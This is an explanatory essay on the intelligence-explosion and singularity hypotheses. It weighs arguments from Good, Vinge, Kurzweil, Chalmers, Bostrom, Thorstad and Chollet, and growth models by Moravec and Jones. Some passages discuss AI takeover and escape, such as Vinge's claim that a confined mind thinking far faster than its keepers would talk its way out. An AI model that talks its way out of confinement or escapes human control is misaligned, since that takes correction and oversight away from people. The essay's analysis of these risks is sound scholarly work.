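# Whether an intelligence explosion or technological singularity is likely, and whether change will stay recognisably human

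## What Good, Vinge and their critics claimed

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good put forward the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve machines and their intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge put forward the related idea of a technological singularity, the point after which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible for people to foresee. Some critics expect progress in AI to slow and level off. Others expect people and their institutions to set the pace at which life changes, however clever the machines become.

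The original texts on the intelligence explosion and the technological singularity make different predictions for different reasons, though later writers often treat the two ideas as one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the terms as two names for the same chain of events. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the singularity as a later label for what Good had proposed.

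### Good's explosion

Good had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people's "feeble powers", as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in a history of such ideas. Good (1959) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM on early neural networks. He wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology. He thought the outcome could be utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

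Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, filled in the steps. The first was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby could probably be built at many times the expense, and adding a small percentage to that cost would reach "the baby Newton and better". The builders would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a footnote, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. This is a fairly modest definition, since it doesn't involve infinite speed or a transformation within hours.

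The most quoted version of Good's argument is in his 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually drop this condition.

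That clause qualifies only the remark about the last invention. On Good's reasoning, a disobedient machine would also set off an explosion. The clause is also odd because it requires the machine itself to explain how to control it. Good still wanted the machine built. His paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building one early, a claim Barrat connects with the Cold War and the other dangers of the time. In a 1998 biographical note for a computing award, however, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a machine takeover.

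Good's argument also depends on how much more an ultraintelligent machine would cost than a human-level one, a step that gets less attention than it deserves. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that nobody need build a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical but, in a passage Barrat quotes, thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would produce ultraintelligence. If he was right, machines would pass through human level quickly, but if he was badly wrong, they could stay near it for a long time before any explosion. Philosophers have since identified other points where the inference might fail.

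### Vinge's singularity and Kurzweil's curve

Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up", from people merging closely enough with computers to count as superhuman, or from biologists improving the brain.

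Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that change would be fast. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speed would leave us as far behind as we have left the lower animals, and would create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale".

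Vinge used the word "singularity" for the point where "our models must be discarded". John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching singularity in human affairs, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. He credited Good with describing the runaway growth of machine intelligence but faulted him for not pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be a tool for humans, any more than humans are tools for rabbits.

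Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind that speed alone doesn't produce. A dog's mind running for a thousand dog-years, for example, might never reach one human insight. He thought the coming era would be strange because of strongly superhuman minds, which could copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. He thought the result would be alien to our idea of a person even if everything went well.

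The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to spread the word "singularity", and he meant something else by it. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claimed that technical progress has been speeding up since technology began, and evolution before it, because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective it also attracts more resources, which adds a second push. In 2001 he put the rate of progress at a doubling every decade, so that a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years. The sum works if one counts each decade at the pace it ends with: twenty years' worth in the first decade, forty in the next, and forty more in the five years after that. The same method gives about 20,000 years' worth for the whole twenty-first century. (A smoothly rising curve with the same doubling time gives nearer 15,000.)

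Vinge thought superhuman minds would cause the great acceleration, whereas Kurzweil thought it had long been under way and would produce superhuman machines as it continued. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, reports that Kurzweil later dated a machine able to do everything a person can to 2029 and the Singularity to 2045. Unlike Vinge, he also held that people can already make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity.

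### Shapes of growth

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of the growth curve, and the participants use the terms for it loosely. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but if each improvement is as large in percentage terms as the last and they arrive at ever shorter intervals, growth is faster than exponential.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, and it can be slow. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's technology-policy centre CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year, which takes about 70 years to double. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Every quantity in the table starts at 1. The linear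 one gains 1 each period, the exponential one doubles, and the super-exponential one doubles, then triples, then quadruples, and so on. The S-curve almost doubles at first and has a ceiling of 100.

| Period | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 13.9 |
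| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 362,880 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 | 91.2 |

At period 3 the S-curve stands at 7.5 and the exponential at 8, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. By period 10 the exponential is eleven times as high. Kevin Kenny, a reader of Felten's post, concluded that nobody can tell from the curve where it will bend until it is nearly there. This is a problem for both sides, because a steep curve doesn't prove that growth will run away, and knowing that growth eventually ends doesn't tell us when.

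The super-exponential column becomes enormous but is finite at every date, whereas singular growth reaches infinity at a finite date. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess extends a forecast of Kurzweil's in which one doubling takes 14 years, the next 7 and the next 3.5. The fifteenth doubling would take about eight hours, and if the doublings continued forever, the infinite series would fit inside 28 years. Bess regards this as plainly absurd. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite and would only look infinite to people as they are now. His "double" exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially, is super-exponential but not singular.

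Felten sees no theoretical basis for expecting literal infinity, and adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human population and output did grow that way over the long run. He expected limits to constrain growth eventually, but thought most people would call it a singularity if growth rates first rose much further. That seems right, so disproving infinite growth leaves most of the question open.

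### Four claims in one word

The word "singularity" combines at least four claims: that machines will surpass people in ability, that each improvement will speed up the next, that this rise in ability will be fast and very large, and that human life will then become impossible to foresee.

Someone can accept that machines will become more intelligent than people and still reject an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam imagines a machine twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it, and supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. The machine can then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself (the square root of 2 is about 1.41). The next two gains are about 19% and 9%, and no successor ever exceeds twice the first machine's intelligence. Naam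 took the square from approximate methods in computational chemistry, so his figures illustrate a possibility and are not measurements of AI. He also points out that Intel has used computers to design better chips for decades, while the doubling time for chips stayed roughly constant.

Improvement can also accelerate and still produce only a modest gain. Suppose each new system is 10% more capable than the last and halves the time needed to build its successor, but the builders run out of electricity after five rounds. The final system would be only about 60% more capable than the original.

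A fast and very large rise in intelligence need not make life unforeseeable. Kurzweil expected such a rise and claimed he could foresee a fair amount of what would follow. Life might also become unforeseeable without one. Von Neumann, as Vinge read him, thought ordinary technical progress might be enough to stop human affairs from continuing as we know them, with no superhuman mind involved.

### The opposing view

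Some critics argue that machine intelligence will follow an S-curve, because each further gain is harder to achieve than the last or because some limit intervenes. Good and Vinge both considered this possibility. In 1962 Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were merely "fantastically useful", but he thought it "odds on" that there was none. An editor of the volume added below his chapter that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. Vinge described a future in which people cannot automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, so hardware performance levels off and nothing ever "wakes up". He wrote that this would seem a golden age but would also be the end of progress.

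Kurzweil's own law allows for levelling-off. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, gives exponential growth until it is exhausted, and then a new method takes over. By his count, integrated circuits were the fifth such method in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Both sides therefore accept that individual methods run out, but they disagree about whether a replacement always turns up.

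The height of the ceiling on machine ability matters at least as much as its existence. If the S-curve in the table represents machine ability, with 1 as the human level, growth slows and stops as the critics say, but only after machines reach nearly a hundred times the human level. If the periods are months, that is an intelligence explosion by Good's definition. The S-curve is an objection to Good only if the ceiling is low or machines approach it slowly.

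The opposing view also holds that change will stay recognisably human, meaning that people can still understand and influence what is happening, and that human relations and institutions (families, firms, courts, governments) remain in place. Even very fast change counts as recognisably human if people can follow and redirect it, while slow change does not if it gradually takes decisions out of their hands.

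Naam argues that the first machine smarter than a person would not come close to equalling the combined abilities of the tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of people who contribute to an advanced computer system. It might receive "good job offers" from companies such as Intel or Google, but it would not take over the world. In GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a self-described sceptic goes further and says that a product such as Siri, Apple's voice assistant, displays our own intelligence, agency and interests. That remark was about the assistants of 2015, and it applies much more easily to a tool that answers questions than to a system that designs its own successor.

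Kurzweil's future does not stay recognisably human by the definition above, because he predicted that progress would "rupture our ability to follow it" and get out of our control. He promised in the same essay that "our civilization will remain human", but he stretched the meaning of "human" beyond its biological origins. Vinge thought that people could neither prevent the Singularity nor confine the machines. He argued that each advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first, and that a confined mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would in time talk its way out. He thought people could still have some influence at the start by setting initial conditions that made the outcome less harmful, though he admitted that the right ones might be hard to identify. Enthusiasts had not settled whether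 people could understand posthumans at all, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the question in an email discussion that Vinge joined.

These claims are separate and need different evidence. Tests of AI systems against skilled people, and the judgement of forecasters, bear on whether machines will surpass us. To find out whether each improvement speeds the next, we need to know how much progress an extra unit of research effort produces, what AI agents achieve when set to do AI research, and whether the companies that use them most are speeding up. Mathematical models can identify the conditions for runaway improvement, while the long record of past growth and the supply of chips, experiments and data help show whether those conditions hold. Benchmark scores can't settle whether life stays recognisably human, because that depends partly on how quickly firms and households adopt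 the technology and partly on whether the people nominally in charge can still check and change what the machines are doing.

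## Whether Good's argument follows from its premises

Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
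4. Those machines can in turn design better ones, and so on.
5. So machine intelligence will rise rapidly far beyond the human level.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 is reasonable as long as each machine is better than its predecessor at designing machines, and not just at something else, such as chess. Step 5 doesn't follow, because a series of machines can keep improving forever without becoming much more intelligent than the first. Naam's imaginary machine, whose successors never exceed twice its intelligence, satisfies steps 1 to 4.

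The missing premise is that each gain in intelligence yields at least as large a gain in the ability to design the next machine. The table shows three made-up series of machines, each starting at an intelligence of 1. In series A, every machine is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor. Series B starts with a gain of 10% and series C with a gain of 50%, but in both, each percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before, so the missing premise is false from the start.

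| Round | A: 10% every time | B: 10%, then shrinking | C: 50%, then shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 16 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 48 |
| 50 | 117 | 2.6 | 84 |
| Limit | none | 2.7 | 87 |

A small shortfall, repeated often enough, reduces unlimited growth to the weak growth of series B. But series C violates the premise just as badly and still passes ten times its starting level in the eighth round. So the premise would be enough for unlimited growth, but a very large rise can happen without it. Both Good's defenders and his critics tend to overlook this.

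Good's steps don't include a time scale either. Series A needs 73 rounds to reach a thousand, which would take about six years if each round takes a month and 730 years if each takes a decade. "Rapidly" in step 5 therefore needs a separate premise about how long a round takes.

### Three attempts to fill the gap

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that human-level AI would lead to AI above the human level, and that this would lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last step rests on the premise missing from Good's argument, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He allowed that war, disaster or deliberate restraint might interrupt the process. He also noted that the argument would work equally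 well with some other capacity in place of intelligence, so it doesn't depend on a particular theory of intelligence.

Chalmers offered little support for a claim as strong as "always". He gave the example of Alan Turing, whose design abilities he thought were only slightly greater than an average person's. That small difference had a huge effect on what was designed, since Turing produced a computer where the average person would have produced "nothing of importance".

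In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes two objections to this example. The first is that it samples the curve at a single point, and a sceptic can agree that returns were excellent there. That point is also favourable, since it comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. The second is that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. If the example is only about design ability, it is no longer obvious that Turing's advantage was small, or that his machines had any design ability at all. Both objections seem right to the extent that the Turing example gives almost no support to "always", though they don't show that the thesis is false.

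Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), replaced the thesis with a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The formula is true more or less by definition, so the growth it predicts depends on how these two quantities change. Suppose the machine does the design work, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort and growth is linear. In Bostrom's most dramatic case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises (he sets it at 1 divided by the level of intelligence), so growth is singular and intelligence reaches infinity after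 18 months.

Bostrom's evidence that improvement would get easier was Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity roughly every two years. He supposed that capacity, counting software advances too, had doubled every 18 months while design effort stayed about constant. If so, the same effort produced ever larger absolute gains. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant, citing an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. He also denies that intelligence doubled whenever hardware capacity did.

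Thorstad also goes through Bostrom's other reasons. Three describe plausible improvements: simplifying a computer emulation of a brain once one exists, training a system on far more text (Bostrom's example was the Library of Congress), and running it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these gains would happen but sees no reason for them to continue until they produce superintelligence. The other two are that one clever software insight might be enough and that a system might cross a threshold and apply its general reasoning to itself. Thorstad thinks these merely restate the hope. That is a little harsh on the threshold idea, which at least describes a mechanism, but Bostrom gives no evidence of where the threshold lies.

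In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky instead treated the missing premise as an open question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He compared it to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each fission triggers on average slightly more than one further fission, and dies away if it triggers slightly fewer. For AI, the question is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He looked for an answer in human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains apparently didn't become steeply harder along the way.

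Yudkowsky's evidence is better than one man's career because it covers a long stretch of the curve. But it stops at human intelligence, so Thorstad's objection about local evidence applies here too, though less strongly. Natural selection also works very differently from a research laboratory, and the pressure it put on intelligence may have increased as our ancestors came to compete mainly with one another.

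### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, both of which other critics dispute. He attacks only the growth assumption. He uses "the singularity hypothesis" for an intelligence explosion in which self-improving machines grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond the average person and control human destiny. He gives five reasons for doubting this hypothesis, so his case doesn't rest on the weakness of other people's arguments.

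Thorstad's opening reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means improbable before one looks at the particular evidence, and he thinks sustained, accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude easily qualifies. But how improbable such growth is depends on what one compares it with. In the discussion under Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made Christiano's point that growth has accelerated over human history, which would make further acceleration less strange. Thorstad thought the world had moved from slower to faster modes of growth, none of which was itself accelerating. They disagree about how to read the historical record, and the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence can't resolve that.

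Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad accepts that machines would cope better than people with the volume of existing knowledge, but the difficulty of finding new ideas lies in the problems being studied, so cleverer researchers would face it too.

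All this is plausible, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop would slow down. As machines improve themselves, the problems get harder but the workforce also grows, and the pace of progress depends on which grows faster. In Thorstad's own example of chips, research effort rose eighteenfold while Moore's law produced about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would also have doubled their speed, and the next one would have taken 57% as long as the one before. (This leaves out the factories and the money, which would not have sped up.) In the discussion of Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI made the general point that growth can accelerate even with strongly diminishing returns. Thorstad agreed that it can if one strengthens the other growth assumptions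 enough. He said he had never called diminishing returns decisive and was asking for an argument strong enough to outweigh them. So the two agree on the logic, but they need a measurement of the returns to AI research.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If one-tenth of a process can't be made faster, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast, even if the rest becomes instantaneous. In AI, that tenth might be mining, power generation or the construction of chip plants. In a comment on the summary, calebp answered that the inputs can partly substitute for each other. For example, a laboratory short of data can look for methods that need less of it, or use computing power to produce more. Another commenter, RobertM, said that the argument proves too much, since bottlenecks didn't prevent machines from becoming superhuman at chess and Go. RobertM's reply is weak, because a Go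 program can practise against itself, which requires no new factories. The reply from calebp is better, though how far the inputs can substitute for each other is an empirical question. A tenfold limit would also still allow rapid progress, since research at ten times the present speed would fit a decade's work into a year.

The fourth reason is physical. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, that packing them closer creates heat, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. He admits that new methods sometimes get round such limits but expects growth to slow in the meantime. Hardly anyone denies that there is a ceiling somewhere. RobertM offered an armchair argument that it is high: people must be "pretty close to the stupidest possible things" that could design something smarter than themselves, since the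 first species able to do so would do it as soon as it was barely able. If people can do it at all, this is a fairly good argument that there is room above us, but it doesn't tell us how hard it would be to get there. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence. It might stop much earlier, for example at the best that neural networks can do, or for lack of training data on skills that nobody has written down.

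### Chess ratings and the problem of scale

Thorstad's last reason seems the most empirical. He cites a 2022 paper by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every case the computing power applied to the task had grown exponentially, while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence kept pace with hardware, he says, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years.

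But whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Ord, writing about such claims in general rather than Thorstad's in particular, points out that chess researchers measure progress in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. The underlying model gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. On the standard scale, every 400 points of rating multiplies those odds by ten. The table leaves out draws.

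| Lead in rating points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If a chess program gains 400 rating points every decade against an opponent that stays the same, its rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially, and the share of games it wins follows an S-curve. All three correctly describe the same games, so we can't conclude from the chess record that progress in chess is "really" linear. Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is the natural one.

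Ord's point weakens Thorstad's claim about growth over time more than his claim about growth relative to hardware. Doubling the odds of winning takes about 120 Elo points. If doubling computing power adds fewer points than that, playing strength measured by those odds still grows more slowly than computing power, even though it grows exponentially over time. The records for weather and oil reservoirs would need separate examination, since those fields don't use Elo ratings.

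Thorstad also invited his opponents to produce some other measure of performance that does grow exponentially, and said nobody had supplied a plausible one. The odds of winning are one candidate. Another is the time horizon used by the testing organisation METR, which is the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ord describes its recent growth as exponential or perhaps faster. But he cautions that a system's time horizon could become infinite merely because it was perfectly reliable at one fairly narrow kind of task, and that it might still be bad at learning new things.

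The problem of scale also affects the proportionality thesis. Suppose that each machine in a series is ten times as strong at chess as its predecessor. Strength then rises by the same percentage each time, so the thesis holds. But if we measure the same machines by rating, they go from 2,000 to 2,400 to 2,800 to 3,200, which are gains of 20%, 17% and 14%, so the thesis fails. Until someone fixes a scale, neither "proportionate" nor the claim that returns to intelligence diminish has a definite meaning. Ord notes that growth without limit is less dependent on the choice of scale, since a quantity that rises without limit still does so when one takes its logarithm. Whether each generation takes more or fewer months than the last doesn't depend at all on how anyone measures intelligence, which is a good reason to state the argument in terms of the speed of research.

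### Chollet's objection from surroundings

Turing's case has another weakness, which neither Chalmers nor Thorstad dwells on. When Turing designed a computer, he had more than his own brain to work with, including a mathematical education, an open problem that others had posed, and engineers who knew about valves. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, based a general objection on facts like these in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017).

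Chollet argued that intelligence belongs to a whole situation, not to a brain alone. A brain evolved to run a particular body in a particular environment, and a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. A child who grows up without human company does not acquire human abilities. Most people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve exceptional things. Most of what we can do is stored outside our heads in language, books, tools and other people, so improving one brain, or one machine, removes only one of the limits on what it can achieve. The self-improving system is civilisation as a whole, which has been improving itself for a long time without an explosion. In science, Chollet thought, exponentially growing effort has produced roughly steady progress.

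Yudkowsky replied within weeks. He agreed that surroundings are necessary but said they aren't sufficient, since a chimpanzee raised in a human household doesn't learn physics. The difference between the chimpanzee and a human child lies in the brain, and it is large enough that humans keep chimpanzees in zoos. He also argued that evolution didn't fit the human brain very tightly to its original environment, since people whose ancestors lived on the savannah have walked on the Moon. Differences in IQ among healthy people are tiny compared with the difference between chimpanzees and people, so they are little evidence of what a much larger difference would do.

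DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, reported the month before Chollet's essay, poses a problem for his argument. It learned Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It didn't need the Go culture that people had built up over many centuries. But the rules of Go completely describe the program's world, whereas a designer of chips or drugs has to do experiments and wait for the results to find out how the actual world behaves.

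Chollet's objection works well against a single isolated machine that becomes all-powerful by thought alone. It works less well against a large number of machines that can read what people have written, use the same tools and order the same experiments, because they would draw on our surroundings as well as their own brains. Applied to them, his argument becomes a claim about bottlenecks and about how steeply returns diminish as a civilisation adds researchers, which are Thorstad's second and third reasons.

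### What the argument proves by itself

Much of the disagreement is about how strong a claim Good's argument has to support. Sevilla accused Thorstad of conflating a takeoff within days or months with a slower one that still accelerates. Harris, who wrote the summary, distinguished AI that can do most economically useful work from AI that could overpower everyone however they resisted. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt wanted to reserve the word "singularity" for something in between, such as an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade. Thorstad disputes a claim near the strong end of this range, and he said explicitly that his paper was not about economic growth.

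Other philosophers have since defended a smaller claim. The AI & Humanity Lab's *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* describes the most extreme takeoff scenarios as highly improbable, but calls it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI models can do by enough to matter for safety. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, similarly distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments for it and is much less vulnerable to the objections. They also support the strong version with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model.

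The retreat to a smaller claim is reasonable. Because the proportionality thesis includes the word "always", a single stretch of poor returns refutes it. A tenfold rise needs good returns only for a while, as in series C above, where every gain is smaller than the last. Thorstad's five reasons count strongly against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but much less strongly against a burst that ends. But the smaller claim doesn't justify Good's "unquestionably", because the gains in series B shrink at the same rate as those in series C and the series never reaches three.

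Good's argument proves that if a machine surpasses people at designing machines, it can design one that people could not have designed, and human ability no longer limits how good a design can be. That would be an important event even if nothing else happened. But the argument doesn't prove that the later gains would add up to much or come quickly. Thorstad's reasons don't prove that the gains would be small, and he says they don't make an explosion physically impossible. A stronger conclusion either way requires evidence of how large the early gains are, how fast they shrink and how long each round takes, none of which follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

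## When self-improvement would run away, in mathematical models

Good's argument leaves open how much each gain in ability helps with the next. Mathematical models express that help as a number, and many of them are versions of one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the ability of the AI systems doing the research, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k only sets the unit of time. The exponent r measures how strongly present ability feeds back into progress. When ability doubles, progress becomes 1.4 times as fast if r is 0.5, twice as fast if r is 1, and four times as fast if r is 2. The table gives A at several points in time, with k set to 1 and A starting at 1.

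| r | Time 1 | Time 5 | Time 9 | Time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 613 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 8,103 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |
| 2 | infinite | | | |

If r is below 1, ability keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. When r is 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, growth is singular, which means that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. When r is 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Bess's series.

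The roboticist Hans Moravec said he was surprised that setting the exponent to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) then showed that any exponent above 1 does so, though a smaller one takes longer. With an exponent r of 1.1, the model reaches infinity at time 10, and with r at 1.01 it does so at time 100. Exponents just above and just below 1 therefore lead to very different results in the long run but are hard to tell apart at the start. At time 1, the rows for 0.9, 1 and 1.1 differ by about a tenth.

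These models can still be useful even if Felten is right to doubt literal infinity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares them with theories of gravity, whose equations also contain infinities. Physicists take those infinities as a sign of where the theory stops applying, and they keep using it elsewhere. Some economists had chosen equations to rule out infinite knowledge in finite time, but Sandberg objects that nobody needs a simplified model to hold forever. His objection seems right, because with r at 1.1, A passes a million at about time 7.5, and a model that was accurate until then and wrong afterwards would have predicted most of what anyone wanted to know.

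### Jones's model and the meaning of r

The economist Charles Jones worked out a model of research that gives r a more concrete meaning. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow at a faster percentage rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model:

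dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The other two symbols stand for two ways research gets less productive.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, such as two teams making the same discovery. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, and if λ is 0.5, it raises their output by only 41%.

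The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a given group of researchers can raise the level of technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the percentage they add each year halves each time the level of technology doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β. Ideas get harder to find, so β is above 0 and r is below 1. Technology therefore can't grow even exponentially for long. Steady exponential growth requires an ever-increasing number of researchers, and *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) traces that increase ultimately to population growth.

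Now suppose AI systems as capable as human researchers do all the research, and let A be the efficiency of their software, meaning how many such researchers a given stock of chips can run. The number of researchers is then the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β)

If C stays constant, only the powers of A vary, and their exponents add up to r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, which multiplies its output by 2^λ, but ideas become harder to find, which divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

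The formula can therefore support either side, depending on the values of λ and β. Jones puts β at about 0.2 for Moore's law and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. If λ is 1, r would be 1.8 or −1 respectively. Neither value of β is an estimate for AI software.

### Automating only part of the research

In Jones's framework, growth can run away without full automation. In a 2021 version, machines do a share α (alpha) of research tasks and people do the rest. The machines are capital, and the economy builds more of them as technology makes it richer, so better technology leads to more research even if the population of researchers grows slowly. Setting λ to 1 for simplicity, Jones finds that technology's growth rate equals the population growth rate divided by β − α.

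Suppose population grows at 1% a year and β is two-thirds. Technology then grows at 1.5% a year with no automation, 3% with a third of tasks automated, and 15% with 60% automated. The last few percentage points of automation before two-thirds raise the growth rate far more than the first 60 do. When machines do two-thirds of the tasks, the formula divides by zero, so there is no steady growth rate and the model has a singularity.

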